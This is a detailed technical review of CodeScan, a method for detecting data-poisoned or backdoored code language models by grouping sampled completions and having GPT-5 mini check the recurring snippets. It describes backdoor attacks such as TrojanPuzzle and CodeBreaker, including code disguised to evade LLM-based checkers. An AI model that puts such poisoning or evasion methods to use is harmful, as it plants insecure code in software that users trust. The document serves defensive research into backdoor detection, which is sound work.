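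*Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) tested ways of grouping problem-solving programs by their underlying logic and found that AST similarity corresponded poorly to the true groups. But in *Code Roulette* (2025), which studied how changes to a prompt affect generated code, tree edit distance gave a clearer signal than two general text measures, BLEU (which counts shared word sequences) and BERT embeddings.

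### Grouping programs by what they do

Ravuri and Amarasinghe ask a language model for test inputs, run every sampled program on them, and group the programs that give the same output on every input. If the largest group is big enough, they return a program from it. Otherwise they return nothing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this cut the share of returned answers that were wrong from about 65% to 2%.

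Grouping programs by their test results works well for finding correct ones, but it could hide a vulnerability. Ordinary tests would put the secure and insecure Flask versions in the same group, because they differ only on malicious input. Ravuri and Amarasinghe give the probability that m random tests all miss a difference as (1 − δ)ᵐ, where δ is the share of inputs on which the programs differ. If one input in 1,000 reveals the flaw, 100 random tests will all miss it about 90% of the time.

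Better tests might help. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) starts with all the programs in one group, picks pairs from the largest group, and generates tests intended to make them behave differently. Whenever a test does so, the group splits. An auditor could look for an input containing a malicious script this way, which would separate the two Flask versions.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) instead groups programs by symbolic execution, which runs programs on symbols rather than specific inputs. This can cover many inputs at once but takes much more computation than comparing trees.

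All of these methods need code that can run or that a tool can analyse as a program. CodeScan's completions are fragments of at most 60 tokens, taken from files that may depend on a web server, a network connection or other files. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with BigCodeBench, whose tasks include side effects, random operations and several valid outputs. Requiring identical outputs put valid programs in different groups, so the paper instead grouped programs by whether they met conditions in the task's specification. Using these groups to predict which programs were correct gave a ROC-AUC of 0.668, compared with more than 0.8 on LiveCodeBench.

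Comparing trees avoids running untrusted code, and CodeScan's structural analysis takes only about 0.003 seconds per candidate token. In their sensitivity tests, Yan and colleagues varied the scanner's thresholds and completion length but not its grouping method, so their results don't show how many more attacks tree edit distance or another measure might find, or how many more false alarms it would cause.

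## Deciding which groups are suspicious

Yan and colleagues call this step *divergence analysis*, a name that is easy to misread. *Structural divergence* is how widely a set of completions spreads over different structures, and CodeScan looks for sets where it is low. It seeks groups whose members agree with one another more than ordinary completions would. (Some other scanners compare a suspect model with a reference model, and for them a large divergence is the warning sign.)

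Ordinary models also produce similar completions, so agreement alone is not suspicious. Song and colleagues sampled five answers to each of a set of Python tasks from three ordinary models, then compared small pieces of the answers' syntax trees. The average similarity was 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical mix of pieces. CodeScan's completions should agree less than this, because each comes from a different prompt. But CodeScan has no baseline for comparison, such as how much a clean model's completions agree after the same candidate token. It uses the same three thresholds for every token and vulnerability.

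### One group, two groups or none

At each line, CodeScan sorts its current pool of matching completions into K groups. If pᵢ is the share of the pool in group i, the entropy of the split is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is 0 when every completion is in one group. It reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K groups are the same size. CodeScan then decides as follows:

1. If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the second largest, keep only the largest.
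2. Otherwise, if the entropy is more than 0.85 of its maximum, stop following this pool.
3. Otherwise, follow the two largest groups separately.

The ratio in step 1 is called the *dominance gap*. The paper's text says it must be above 2, but in the pseudocode a ratio of exactly 2 also passes. The minimum size is needed because a group of two or three may be a coincidence.

Suppose the 20 completions for a candidate token form groups of 13, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The largest group is 3.25 times the size of the second, so the scanner keeps it and drops the other seven completions without reaching the entropy step.

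With groups of 7, 5, 4, 2 and 2, the largest is only 1.4 times the size of the second. The shares are 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is about 2.16 bits. This is 0.93 of the maximum for five groups, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the scanner stops.

A split of 20 completions into groups of 9, 7, 1, 1, 1 and 1 also has no dominant group, since 9 is less than twice 7. But two structures account for 16 of the completions, and the entropy is 1.91 bits, which is 0.74 of the maximum 2.58. The scanner follows the groups of 9 and 7 separately.

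BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, makes a similar choice at each token, but it settles on a single token after looking one step ahead. CodeScan keeps both groups and uses later lines to choose between them.

### From one line to the next

A candidate token can still be suspicious after the scanner stops, because the lines saved from before the split may be the attack target. If the scanner stops at the first line, it has nothing to save and moves on to the next token. If a group's completions still agree when they end, the scanner saves them in full.

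Here is an invented example for the candidate token `with`:

```
20 completions
├── 9  with open("index.html") as f:
│   ├── 7  return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
│   │   └── 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1      stop, save two lines
│   └── 2  return json.load(f)    drop
├── 7  with app.app_context():
│   └── 3, 2, 1, 1                stop, save one line
└── 1, 1, 1, 1  other openings    drop
```

The 20 completions split 9/7/1/1/1/1 on their first line, so the scanner follows the two largest groups. In the group of nine, which open a file, seven completions pass the file to Jinja2 on the second line and two read it as data. The Jinja2 group has more than five completions and is more than twice the size of the other, so the scanner keeps it. The seven completions that begin with `app.app_context()` split 3/2/1/1 on the second line. Their entropy is 0.92 of the maximum, so the scanner stops there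 and saves the one line they have in common.

On the third line, the seven Jinja2 completions diverge. The scanner stops again and saves the first two lines, which are the Flask attack target. Both saved snippets then go to the *security checker*, the language model that checks whether a recurring pattern contains the vulnerability.

The search would have failed if the nine completions had split 5/4 on the second line. Neither group would dominate, and the entropy would be 0.99 of the maximum, so the scanner would stop and save only the harmless line that opens the file. It would then have to find the target through another candidate token.

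The example assumes that CodeScan puts the nine `with open` lines in one group, although an unfinished `with` statement doesn't parse on its own. If each of these lines formed its own group, 20 identical lines would count as 20 structures and the search would end immediately. But CodeScan recovers targets that begin this way, so it must match these lines somehow.

Yan and colleagues write that the scanner keeps at most three candidate patterns per token because it limits active branches to two. The pseudocode includes neither limit, so it doesn't show which branch the scanner drops when there are too many. Limiting active branches to two also doesn't guarantee at most three patterns, because whenever one branch stops, the other can split again.

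### Splits that give odd results

The cases in this table come from working through the published rule by hand, not from experiments. Each divides 20 completions.

| Group sizes | Largest ÷ second | Entropy ÷ maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 14 singletons | 6.00 | 0.91 | Keep the six |
| 5 and 15 singletons | 5.00 | 0.94 | Stop |
| 14/6 | 2.33 | 0.88 | Keep the 14 |
| 13/7 | 1.86 | 0.93 | Stop |
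| 10/10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stop |
| 10/9/1 | 1.11 | 0.78 | Follow the ten and the nine |
| 9/9/1/1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | Follow both nines |

A group can pass with only 30% agreement if six of 20 completions match and the other 14 all differ from one another. The entropy of that split is above the threshold, but the scanner checks for a dominant group first. This leniency is useful when a model has learned its target weakly, and the security checker still has to examine the snippet.

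It also flags coincidences. If an ordinary structure has a 10% chance of appearing in each completion, at least six of 20 completions will contain it about 1.1% of the time. With one such structure for each token in a vocabulary of 32,000, about 360 tokens would produce a group of six or more by chance.

The rule seems to let through a good deal of harmless code, judging by the number of checker calls Yan and colleagues report. For a selection of models with backdoors that disabled certificate validation, CodeScan called the security checker 201 times on average. A simpler scanner, which skipped the structural analysis and sent the completions for every token to the checker, made about 602 calls.

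The rule works worst when there are exactly two structures. Suppose that, after a shared opening, some completions contain the insecure target line and the rest all continue with the same safe line. Unless one group is at least twice the size of the other, the entropy is above 0.91 of its maximum, so the scanner stops and saves the shared opening without the target. This happens even if 13 of the 20 completions contain the target. The scanner keeps the target if 14 do.

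If 14 completions are safe and six are insecure, the scanner keeps the safe group and discards the insecure one, which is the target. It would have kept the same six insecure completions if the safe ones had differed from one another. Whether the scanner keeps a target therefore depends on how much the model's other completions vary, as well as on how often the model writes the target.

A single stray completion can change whether the method continues. It stops on a 10/10 split but continues with both large groups on a 10/9/1 split. The third group raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.23, but it also raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.58, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.78 even though the completions are more varied. Dividing by a fixed number, such as log₂ 20, would remove this effect, but the 0.85 threshold would also need to change.

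Small pools cause a different problem, because the scanner can follow a group with only one member. When all 20 completions are still in the pool, the scanner always stops if no group has more than five members, but later there may be fewer completions left. If seven split 5/1/1, the largest group is too small to count as dominant, but the entropy is only 0.72 of the maximum, so the scanner follows the group of five and one of the two single completions. A single completion cannot split further, so its code could reach the security checker without having recurred, unless the program has some further safeguard.

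The pseudocode also needs a special case for when all the completions match. It begins by reading the size of the second-largest group, which doesn't exist in that case, so a literal implementation would fail on the clearest example of low divergence. The obvious fix is to keep the single group, perhaps only if it has more than five members, which would also exclude lone completions. Yan and colleagues plan to release their code after an internal review, and it should show how they handled this case.

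### What 20 completions can reveal

Even a sensible rule can go wrong on a small sample. Take the case of two structures again, and suppose the model writes the target 65% of the time and the same safe line otherwise. The scanner needs at least 14 insecure completions out of 20, and it will get them in only about 42% of scans. If the model writes the target 80% of the time, the figure is 91%. (Both calculations assume that the probability is the same after every prompt.)

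Small samples also tend to make entropy look too low, because they miss many of the rare groups that contribute to the true entropy. Researchers who study the uncertainty of language models have run into this problem when they sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. In that work, high entropy is the warning sign, because a model that keeps changing its answer may be making it up.

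*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the usual calculation underestimates the true entropy. It corrects the entropy by estimating how many groups exist, including those missing from the sample. With ten answers per question, this correction gave the smallest errors among comparable methods across five models and four datasets.

*SENECA* (2026), which also deals with entropy in small samples, describes a quick way to judge how much a sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next completion has an unseen structure is the number of singletons divided by the number of observations. For six matching completions and 14 singletons, this is 14/20, or about 70%. The 15 observed structures are therefore probably a small part of what the model can write at that point. The estimate is rough for CodeScan because every completion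 comes from a different prompt.

It's hard to say which way this bias pushes CodeScan's decisions, because finding more structures would usually raise the entropy but would also raise the maximum that the scanner divides by. An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by using more prompts, though this would take more compute. The minimum group size would then have to rise, because six completions are 30% of 20 but only 6% of 100.

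### Rebuilding the snippet by vote

A majority vote reduces each saved group to one snippet. The vote compares types of expression, not exact wordings. Suppose a group in the certificate example has 12 members. Seven calls contain `verify=flag_enc`, two contain `verify=False`, and three are safe because they omit `verify`. In a syntax tree, `flag_enc` is a name and `False` is a constant. The vote is therefore seven for a name, two for a constant and three for no argument, so the rebuilt call contains `verify=flag_enc`.

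The vote can miss a flaw that is written in two different ways. If four calls contain `verify=flag_enc`, three contain `verify=False` and five have no `verify` argument, seven of the 12 are insecure, but the rebuilt call would be safe because "missing" is the most common single type.

The vote can also undo the leniency of the grouping rule. Six insecure calls are enough to form a group if they share a distinct structure. If normalisation groups them with eight safe calls, the larger group passes more easily, but the vote leaves out `verify` by eight to six. The security checker runs only on the rebuilt snippet, so it can't catch the mistake. This is more likely with a weakly poisoned model.

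### Changing the settings

Yan and colleagues tested how much the thresholds matter by changing one setting at a time. They gave CodeScan the correct first token of each attack target and counted how many targets it recovered from the poisoned models. With the default settings, it recovered 82 of 84.

| Setting | Default | Values tested | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 0.85 | 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | Little change |
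| Minimum dominance gap | 2 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | Little change |
| Size the largest group must exceed | 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Little change |
| Completion length, in tokens | 60 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | Large drop at 20, steady from 60 |

Only short completions clearly hurt detection, because a model limited to 20 tokens often can't finish the attack target. Completions of 80 or 100 tokens include more unrelated code, but the scanner discards most of it when the group scatters, so the extra length mainly adds computation.

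The other results suggest that the two largest groups were rarely close in size in these models. Setting the minimum dominance gap to 1, which lets the scanner keep the largest group of six or more even if another group is the same size, made little difference. Most targets presumably formed groups large enough to pass at any setting. The attacker had tampered with 1% to 5% of these models' training examples, and weaker poisoning would probably produce more borderline splits.

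Yan and colleagues describe the test as a conservative estimate of what a full scan can do, because a full scan may find the target through another token before it reaches the correct one. That is reasonable for detection, but the test doesn't measure false alarms, since it used only poisoned models and only the correct first token. Shen and colleagues' test of BAIT's settings doesn't measure false alarms either, because every model was poisoned. In that test, BAIT gave a Q-score above 0.9 in 47 of 50 trials with random settings.

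The thresholds probably matter most for false alarms. If the largest group needed only two members, two matching completions would pass whenever the other 18 all differed. That would do no harm in a test that starts from the right token, but a full scan could send the security checker harmless snippets for thousands of other tokens, giving it more chances to make a mistake.

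## Checking whether a recurring pattern is insecure

Most of the recurring snippets that CodeScan finds are harmless. Yan and colleagues give the example of the candidate token `month`, which code models tend to continue with `= ['January', 'February', 'March', ...]` whatever the prompt. The completions are nearly identical, but a clean model would write the same list, so CodeScan needs a separate step to decide whether a recurring pattern is insecure.

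### One named flaw at a time

CodeScan uses GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, to check whether each surviving snippet contains one particular vulnerability, such as disabled certificate validation. If GPT-5 mini finds the vulnerability in a snippet, CodeScan stops the scan, reports the scanned model as poisoned, and presents the snippet as the recovered attack target. If GPT-5 mini doesn't find it in any snippet from any candidate token, CodeScan reports the scanned model as clean of that vulnerability and moves on to the next one on the list.

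A static analyser could do this job for Simple, Covert and TrojanPuzzle but not for CodeBreaker, so Yan and colleagues use a language model.

The scanner works without knowing the trigger, but the defender has to specify the class of vulnerability. That class determines which prompts to use. It also narrows what the security checker has to look for, which makes the code easier to check correctly.

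A "clean" verdict applies only to the classes of flaw tested, and may apply to only part of a class. One of the three flaws in the main experiments is CWE-200, the public catalogue's entry for exposing sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it, for example by printing a password in an error message. The experiments test only one form of it, in which a program accepts connections on all of a computer's network interfaces. Likewise, the prompts for cross-site scripting are Flask files, so they might not reveal a model that writes the flaw only in another web framework.

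Adding a class of flaw takes little work if the auditor knows what the flaw looks like. Yan and colleagues added path traversal (CWE-22), which lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder, and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), where loading a data file can run code hidden in it. For each flaw, they put a Simple backdoor into three models. CodeScan detected all six, taking between 8 seconds and 11 minutes. These were easy cases because the attack targets weren't disguised and the auditor was already looking for the right flaw.

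### How often the checker recognises insecure code

To choose a checker, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark from the 15 vulnerabilities in the CodeBreaker study. For each vulnerability, GPT-4 wrote ten samples disguised to evade static analysis and ten disguised further to evade detectors based on GPT-4. All 300 samples were vulnerable.

The paper reports two tests of each model. In the first, the model had to report up to three vulnerabilities in the code without a hint. In the second, the model was told the true vulnerability and had to say whether the code contained it, which is closer to what CodeScan does. The paper calls the second test "one-shot" prompting, a term that usually means giving the model a worked example. The table shows how many samples each model recognised, out of 150 in each set.

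| Model | Evades static analysis, flaw not named | Evades static analysis, flaw named | Evades GPT-4, flaw not named | Evades GPT-4, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54 | 101 | 18 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 142 | 150 | 142 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 137 | 149 | 133 | 150 |

GPT-4's scores in the last two columns are low partly because the disguise algorithm used GPT-4 as the detector to evade. The two newer models' scores show how well they detect flaws disguised to evade an older model. When the flaw is named, their results on the disguised set differ by three samples out of 150, which is too small a difference to justify paying for the larger model. Yan and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini because it was cheaper and faster.

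Naming the flaw in the question helped most with some of the vulnerabilities in the main experiments. Without a hint, GPT-5 mini recognised only four of the ten Flask samples that evade static analysis, and GPT-5.4 recognised only three of the ten samples that open a program to every network interface. When the question named the flaw, both models recognised all ten in each case.

However, this benchmark measures only how often a checker misses insecure code, so one that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. False alarms are a real risk, since *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that the framing of a request changes language models' verdicts on vulnerabilities, including for CWE-200. Naming a flaw in the question may help a checker detect it, but could also make the checker more likely to report it in safe code.

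### False alarms

CodeScan needs a very low false-alarm rate because wrongly flagging a single snippet is enough to classify a clean model as backdoored. If the checker wrongly flags a harmless snippet with probability e, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless snippets is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For 200 snippets, that chance is 87% at an error rate of 1% and still 18% at an error rate of 0.1%. In practice, errors won't be fully independent, since many tokens lead to similar snippets.

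Recent tests of language models as vulnerability detectors have found much higher error rates than these. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of functions. Each pair contained a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. The models judged each function separately. One of the models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that Yan and colleagues also tried as CodeScan's checker.

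| Model | Flagged both | Flagged only the vulnerable one | Flagged neither | Flagged only the fixed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 18% | 27% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46% | 23% | 24% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 got both functions right in only 11% of pairs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67, about what a model would get by flagging every function. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than chance would explain. The models' verdicts seem to have depended mainly on the code that the two functions shared, and little on the fix.

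These figures probably overstate the problem for CodeScan. The functions were in C and C++, and the question didn't name a vulnerability. Some functions can't be judged safe or unsafe without seeing other code, and a function with one flaw fixed may still contain another. The pairs were also unusually hard because each safe function was nearly identical to an unsafe one, whereas a harmless recurring pattern such as a list of months looks nothing like an insecure one such as disabled certificate validation.

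Other tests also show many false alarms. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a standard set of safe and unsafe web code. The model caught nearly all the injection and path traversal flaws but flagged 97% to 100% of the safe samples in those categories. It would have scored very well on a benchmark with only vulnerable code, such as Yan and colleagues'. For insecure cookies, it raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the flaws.

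Larger models do better, though not well enough for a scanner that makes hundreds of checks. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, found that six leading models, including GPT-5.4, wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of safe functions in C, Java and Python. (They also promote a competing model of their own, which did best in their test.)

*ZeroFalse* (2025) reported better results from using language models to filter a static analyser's warnings. It gave the models guidance on the specific class of flaw and a trace of how data moved through the program. With this help, GPT-5 and other leading models were reliable on cross-site scripting and injection, but the models differed more from one another on weak cryptography. CodeScan also tells its checker which flaw to look for, but a snippet from a 60-token completion can't show where the data came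 from or where it goes.

Even a strong model that can inspect a whole project makes mistakes that take people time to find. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a blog post by the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes a report produced with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that one was real, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false alarms, so the model was better at spotting faulty code than at deciding whether the fault was a security problem.

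An auditor could ask several checkers and judge a model backdoored only when they agree. This would cut false alarms, but it might also miss real backdoors. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo ran three models on the same open-source software. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed repeats and false positives, only one had been found by all three models. Checkers would presumably agree more often on whether a short snippet contains a named flaw than on what to report from a large project.

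### The checker's mistakes in CodeScan

In the main experiments, CodeScan wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models, both because of checker errors. This is much better than would be expected from the detection studies, probably because most recurring snippets don't resemble the flaw being checked for. The result also reflects some tuning, since Yan and colleagues told the checker to ignore one socket call that clean models often write.

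The checker made a third mistake on a poisoned model. CodeScan stops at the first snippet the checker calls vulnerable, so a false alarm can end the scan before it reaches the real attack target. CodeScan then correctly labels the model poisoned, but only by luck, and the recovered snippet would mislead anyone who used it to investigate the attack. Yan and colleagues count such cases as failures because they require the recovered code to contain the vulnerability the attacker planted.

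One of the three mistakes involved an invalid constant. Python's `INADDR_ANY` stands for all of a computer's network interfaces, so a program that uses it to accept connections may have the third flaw in the experiments. The recovered snippet contained `INADDR - ANY - N - N` instead. The checker treated this as a constant named `INADDR_ANY_N_N` and flagged the code as vulnerable, although no such constant exists. A syntax check on the expression wouldn't have caught the mistake, because Python parses it as subtraction and fails only when the program runs and it can't find the names.

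In the other two cases, the checker flagged harmless or incomplete code that looked like the target vulnerability but didn't meet the conditions for it. This is the more common kind of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It found that language models make almost no mistakes about a program's local structure and err mainly in judging whether the program is vulnerable.

### Code disguised against a newer checker

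An attacker can also use a newer model to disguise the code. Yan and colleagues repeated CodeBreaker's procedure with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4, having it rewrite the insecure Flask code until it could no longer detect the flaw. They then asked three related models to find any vulnerability in the result, without naming one. GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the disguised code did but reported no vulnerability, because it didn't classify the behaviour as a confirmed flaw. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini each reported a vulnerability, but Yan and colleagues judged both answers incorrect.

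The GPT-5 mini result is questionable. The model answered that the code allowed template injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into a page template. GPT-5 had given the same answer for the undisguised code. The actual flaw is cross-site scripting, so both answers were inexact, but the disguise doesn't seem to have changed much. The test also omitted CodeScan's usual question, which names the vulnerability and which GPT-5 mini might have answered correctly.

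Yan and colleagues then trained a CodeLlama model to write the disguised code after a trigger. They had no checker they trusted to recognise it, so they gave CodeScan the true first token of the attack target and inspected the output themselves. The structural search had recovered the insecure pattern, though people had to confirm it. In a real audit, nobody would have known the first token. The snippet would have been one of many, and CodeScan would have passed over it if the checker had not flagged it as insecure.

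The search can also fail to recover code that the checker would have flagged. On two models with TrojanPuzzle backdoors, CodeScan recovered a broken version of the target that lacked the dangerous call, so the checker had no vulnerability to recognise.

Because the search and the check are separate steps, an auditor can replace the checker without changing the search. An auditor who saves the recurring snippets from a full scan could later run a better checker on them without sampling the model again.

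Yan and colleagues tried one replacement for GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which auditors can run on their own machines instead of sending code to OpenAI. CodeScan still detected the backdoored models, with about three times the overhead. But the test used only models that CodeScan had already caught with GPT-5 mini and that two simpler scanners had also caught. Qwen tended to flag repaired code in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, and because Yan and colleagues included no clean models, their test doesn't show whether it would also raise false alarms in CodeScan.

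## How well the method detects poisoned models

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 have about 7 billion parameters each and belong to three open families: CodeLlama, QwenCoder and StarCoder. The team poisoned 84 of the 111 and fine-tuned the other 27 on clean data alone. The remaining six models are larger, and all were poisoned.

### The poisoned models

Each of the 84 models had learned one of three flaws: cross-site scripting in Flask pages, disabled certificate validation, or accepting connections on all of a computer's network interfaces. The attacks were Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and two versions of CodeBreaker, one disguised against static analysers and the other against GPT-4 as well. Each attack had a backdoor form and a triggerless form, which makes ten attacks for each of the first two flaws. The network flaw has only eight, because TrojanPuzzle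 needs a word that occurs in both the prompt and the attack target, and there is no such word for that flaw. This gives 28 poisoned models per family.

For the backdoors, Yan and colleagues paired each insecure file, which contained the trigger, with a secure version. For triggerless poisoning, they generally used only insecure files. They randomly chose a poisoning rate of 1% to 5% and one to three passes through the training data, so that the models would differ in how well they learned the target.

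Each scan checked for one flaw and ran for up to six hours. If CodeScan had not found a vulnerable snippet by then, it reported the model as clean.

### What counts as a detection

A detection counted only if the method flagged the poisoned model and recovered code containing the flaw the attacker had planted. Human experts judged whether the code contained that flaw. This standard is sensible because a scanner that flags every model would otherwise appear to find every backdoor.

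The paper's precision and recall need some care, however. If a scanner flags a poisoned model but recovers the wrong code, Yan and colleagues count this as a false positive, which lowers precision and leaves recall alone. CodeScan therefore has a recall of 100% for all three flaws even though it recovered the wrong code from three models. The F1 score is a safer guide, since it comes out the same whether these cases count as false positives or as misses:

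F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of poisoned models with the right target recovered, FP is the number flagged with the wrong code, and FN is the number passed as clean. The counts in the table follow from the paper's precision and recall.

| Flaw | Poisoned models | Right target, CodeScan | F1, CodeScan | Right target, BAIT | F1, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 | 28 | 0.9655 | 4 | 0.2353 |
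| Disabled certificate validation | 30 | 30 | 1.0000 | 1 | 0.0645 |
| Open to all network interfaces | 24 | 23 | 0.9787 | 3 | 0.2222 |

CodeScan recovered the right target from 81 of the 84 models, or 96%. In two of the three failures, both on models with TrojanPuzzle backdoors, it recovered a broken version of the Flask target. In the third, the security checker flagged the wrong snippet and ended the scan.

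The code CodeScan recovered was usually very close to the original. Yan and colleagues measured the distance between the two syntax trees, where 0 means they are identical, and averaged it for each flaw and model family. CodeScan's averages ranged from 0 to 0.117, and BAIT's from 0.525 to 1.

The abstract gives a detection accuracy above 97%. With each of the 117 models counted once, CodeScan classified 115 correctly (98.3%) if it only has to flag a poisoned model, and 112 (95.7%) if it must also identify the right target.

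### BAIT on code

BAIT recovered the right target from only eight of the 84 models, although the scanner had separated poisoned from clean models almost perfectly in Shen and colleagues' tests on ordinary language. In their account of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues report more generally that a detection technique that works for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fails for another.

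The comparison seems fair to BAIT overall. Yan and colleagues raised its maximum sequence length from 20 tokens to 60 so that the attack targets would fit, and they set its Q-score thresholds after looking at its scores on the poisoned models. BAIT stopped as soon as a sequence scored above 0.9, and otherwise flagged the model if the best score exceeded 0.85. If BAIT ran out of time on a poisoned model before reaching the target's true first token, they also gave it that token, help that CodeScan did not get.

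BAIT's main problem was that it flagged clean models almost as often as poisoned ones. It flagged 65 of the 84 poisoned models (77%), usually with the wrong code, and 19 of the 27 clean ones (70%). A flag from BAIT is therefore very weak evidence that a code model is poisoned.

When both methods started from the target's true first token, CodeScan recovered 82 of the 84 targets and BAIT recovered 36 (42.9%). In 24 of its 48 failures, BAIT stopped before completing a sequence because the next tokens varied too much from prompt to prompt. In the other 24, it completed a sequence that lacked the target. Half of these involved the network flaw, where the model typically wrote the first line of the target correctly but turned the following lines into comments.

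BAIT missed more than half of the targets even with the right starting point. It found 36 that way, but only eight in the full scan. The other 28 had to compete with harmless sequences from thousands of other tokens, and some of those 28 scored too low to count even without that competition.

No Q-score threshold would have solved this, because although correct sequences tended to score higher than wrong ones, the two ranges overlapped considerably. In one CodeLlama model, BAIT recovered the complete certificate flaw with a score of only 0.719, because ordinary error handling followed the insecure lines and varied between prompts. In a QwenCoder model, it started from the right token but produced a harmless dictionary called `flag_headers`, containing the long string that identifies a web browser. This scored 0.899, presumably because the string appears in many programs.

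Almost all the examples of correct sequences with high scores came from the version of CodeBreaker disguised to evade GPT-4. Its attack targets are much longer than the others, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the models memorised them more firmly. If so, disguising the code to get past a checker makes it easier for BAIT to find.

### Adding the checker, with and without grouping

Unlike BAIT, CodeScan compares structures and has a security checker. To separate the effects of these two differences, Yan and colleagues tested two more scanners, BAIT with the same checker and CodeScan without its structural analysis.

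BAIT with the checker raised no false alarms on the 27 clean models, compared with 19 for BAIT alone. The checker evidently recognised that lists of months and browser strings are harmless. But it can only judge the code that BAIT recovers, and BAIT often failed to recover the target. In a further comparison, Yan and colleagues picked ten poisoned models on which BAIT with the checker had succeeded and ten on which it had failed. CodeScan recovered the right target from 19 of the 20. (The paper gives BAIT with the checker a recall of 50% in this test, but that figure merely reflects how they picked the models.)

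The scanner without grouping comes closer to matching CodeScan. It wrongly flagged three of the 27 clean models, while CodeScan wrongly flagged two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Grouping mainly adds speed. On a selection of models with backdoors that disabled certificate validation, it cut the average number of checker calls from about 602 to 201. The structural analysis takes only about 0.003 seconds per candidate token, far less time than it saves.

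Grouping should also reduce false alarms. A clean model occasionally writes an insecure line, and without grouping, the checker might flag the model for one such line in 20 completions. CodeScan usually requires a structure to recur before passing it to the checker. The experiment had too few clean models to show whether grouping has this effect.

### Time and cost

CodeScan was also faster than BAIT on average. The table shows the average time, in minutes, to scan a poisoned model.

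| Flaw | CodeScan, backdoors | CodeScan, triggerless | CodeScan, all | BAIT, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 49 | 7 | 28 | 210 |
| Disabled certificate validation | 116 | 64 | 90 | 256 |
| Open to all network interfaces | 102 | 10 | 56 | 351 |

BAIT is slow because it has to query the model again for each token of each sequence, whereas CodeScan samples whole completions. BAIT's times would have been longer without the six-hour limit, as some of its full scans took up to 48 hours. BAIT was faster on CodeLlama models with certificate backdoors, averaging 102 minutes to CodeScan's 160, but it recovered none of those targets and had often stopped early at a harmless sequence.

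CodeScan found triggerless poisoning faster than backdoors for all three flaws. One would expect this, because a model with triggerless poisoning has learned to write the target in contexts like the clean prompts. More first tokens may therefore lead to the target, and the scanner needs to reach only one of them.

These times are all for poisoned models, where a scan ends when the scanner finds something. Most models an auditor scans will presumably be clean, and a correct scan of a clean model continues until it runs out of tokens or time. At six hours per flaw, checking a clean model for ten flaws could take 60 hours, although an auditor with enough hardware could run the scans in parallel.

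The provider of a hosted model would also charge for the queries. Trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary means sending about 164 million tokens of prompts and receiving up to 38 million tokens of completions. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens for both prompts and completions, this would cost about $200 per flaw, not including the checker.

### Larger models and models with several flaws

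The six larger models came from the same three families and had 14, 15 or 34 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues put a backdoor into two models of each size, and CodeScan recovered the right target from all six. Average scanning times ranged from 7 to 54 minutes. The larger set had no clean models, so the test could not measure false alarms at those sizes. The six models with additional flaws, path traversal and unsafe deserialisation, were also all poisoned.

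Yan and colleagues also trained one CodeLlama model with backdoors for all three of the main flaws. CodeScan found each in a separate scan and recovered the code exactly. It took 3 minutes to find the cross-site scripting target, 3 hours 39 minutes for the certificate target, and 5 hours 27 minutes for the network target, which was close to the six-hour limit.

### How certain is the false positive rate?

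The test had far fewer clean models than poisoned ones, so the false positive rates are uncertain. The last column of this table gives exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Scanner | Clean models wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 2 of 27 | 7.41% | 0.9% to 24.3% |
| BAIT | 19 of 27 | 70.37% | 49.8% to 86.2% |
| BAIT with the checker | 0 of 27 | 0% | 0% to 12.8% |
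| Checker without grouping | 3 of 27 | 11.11% | 2.4% to 29.2% |

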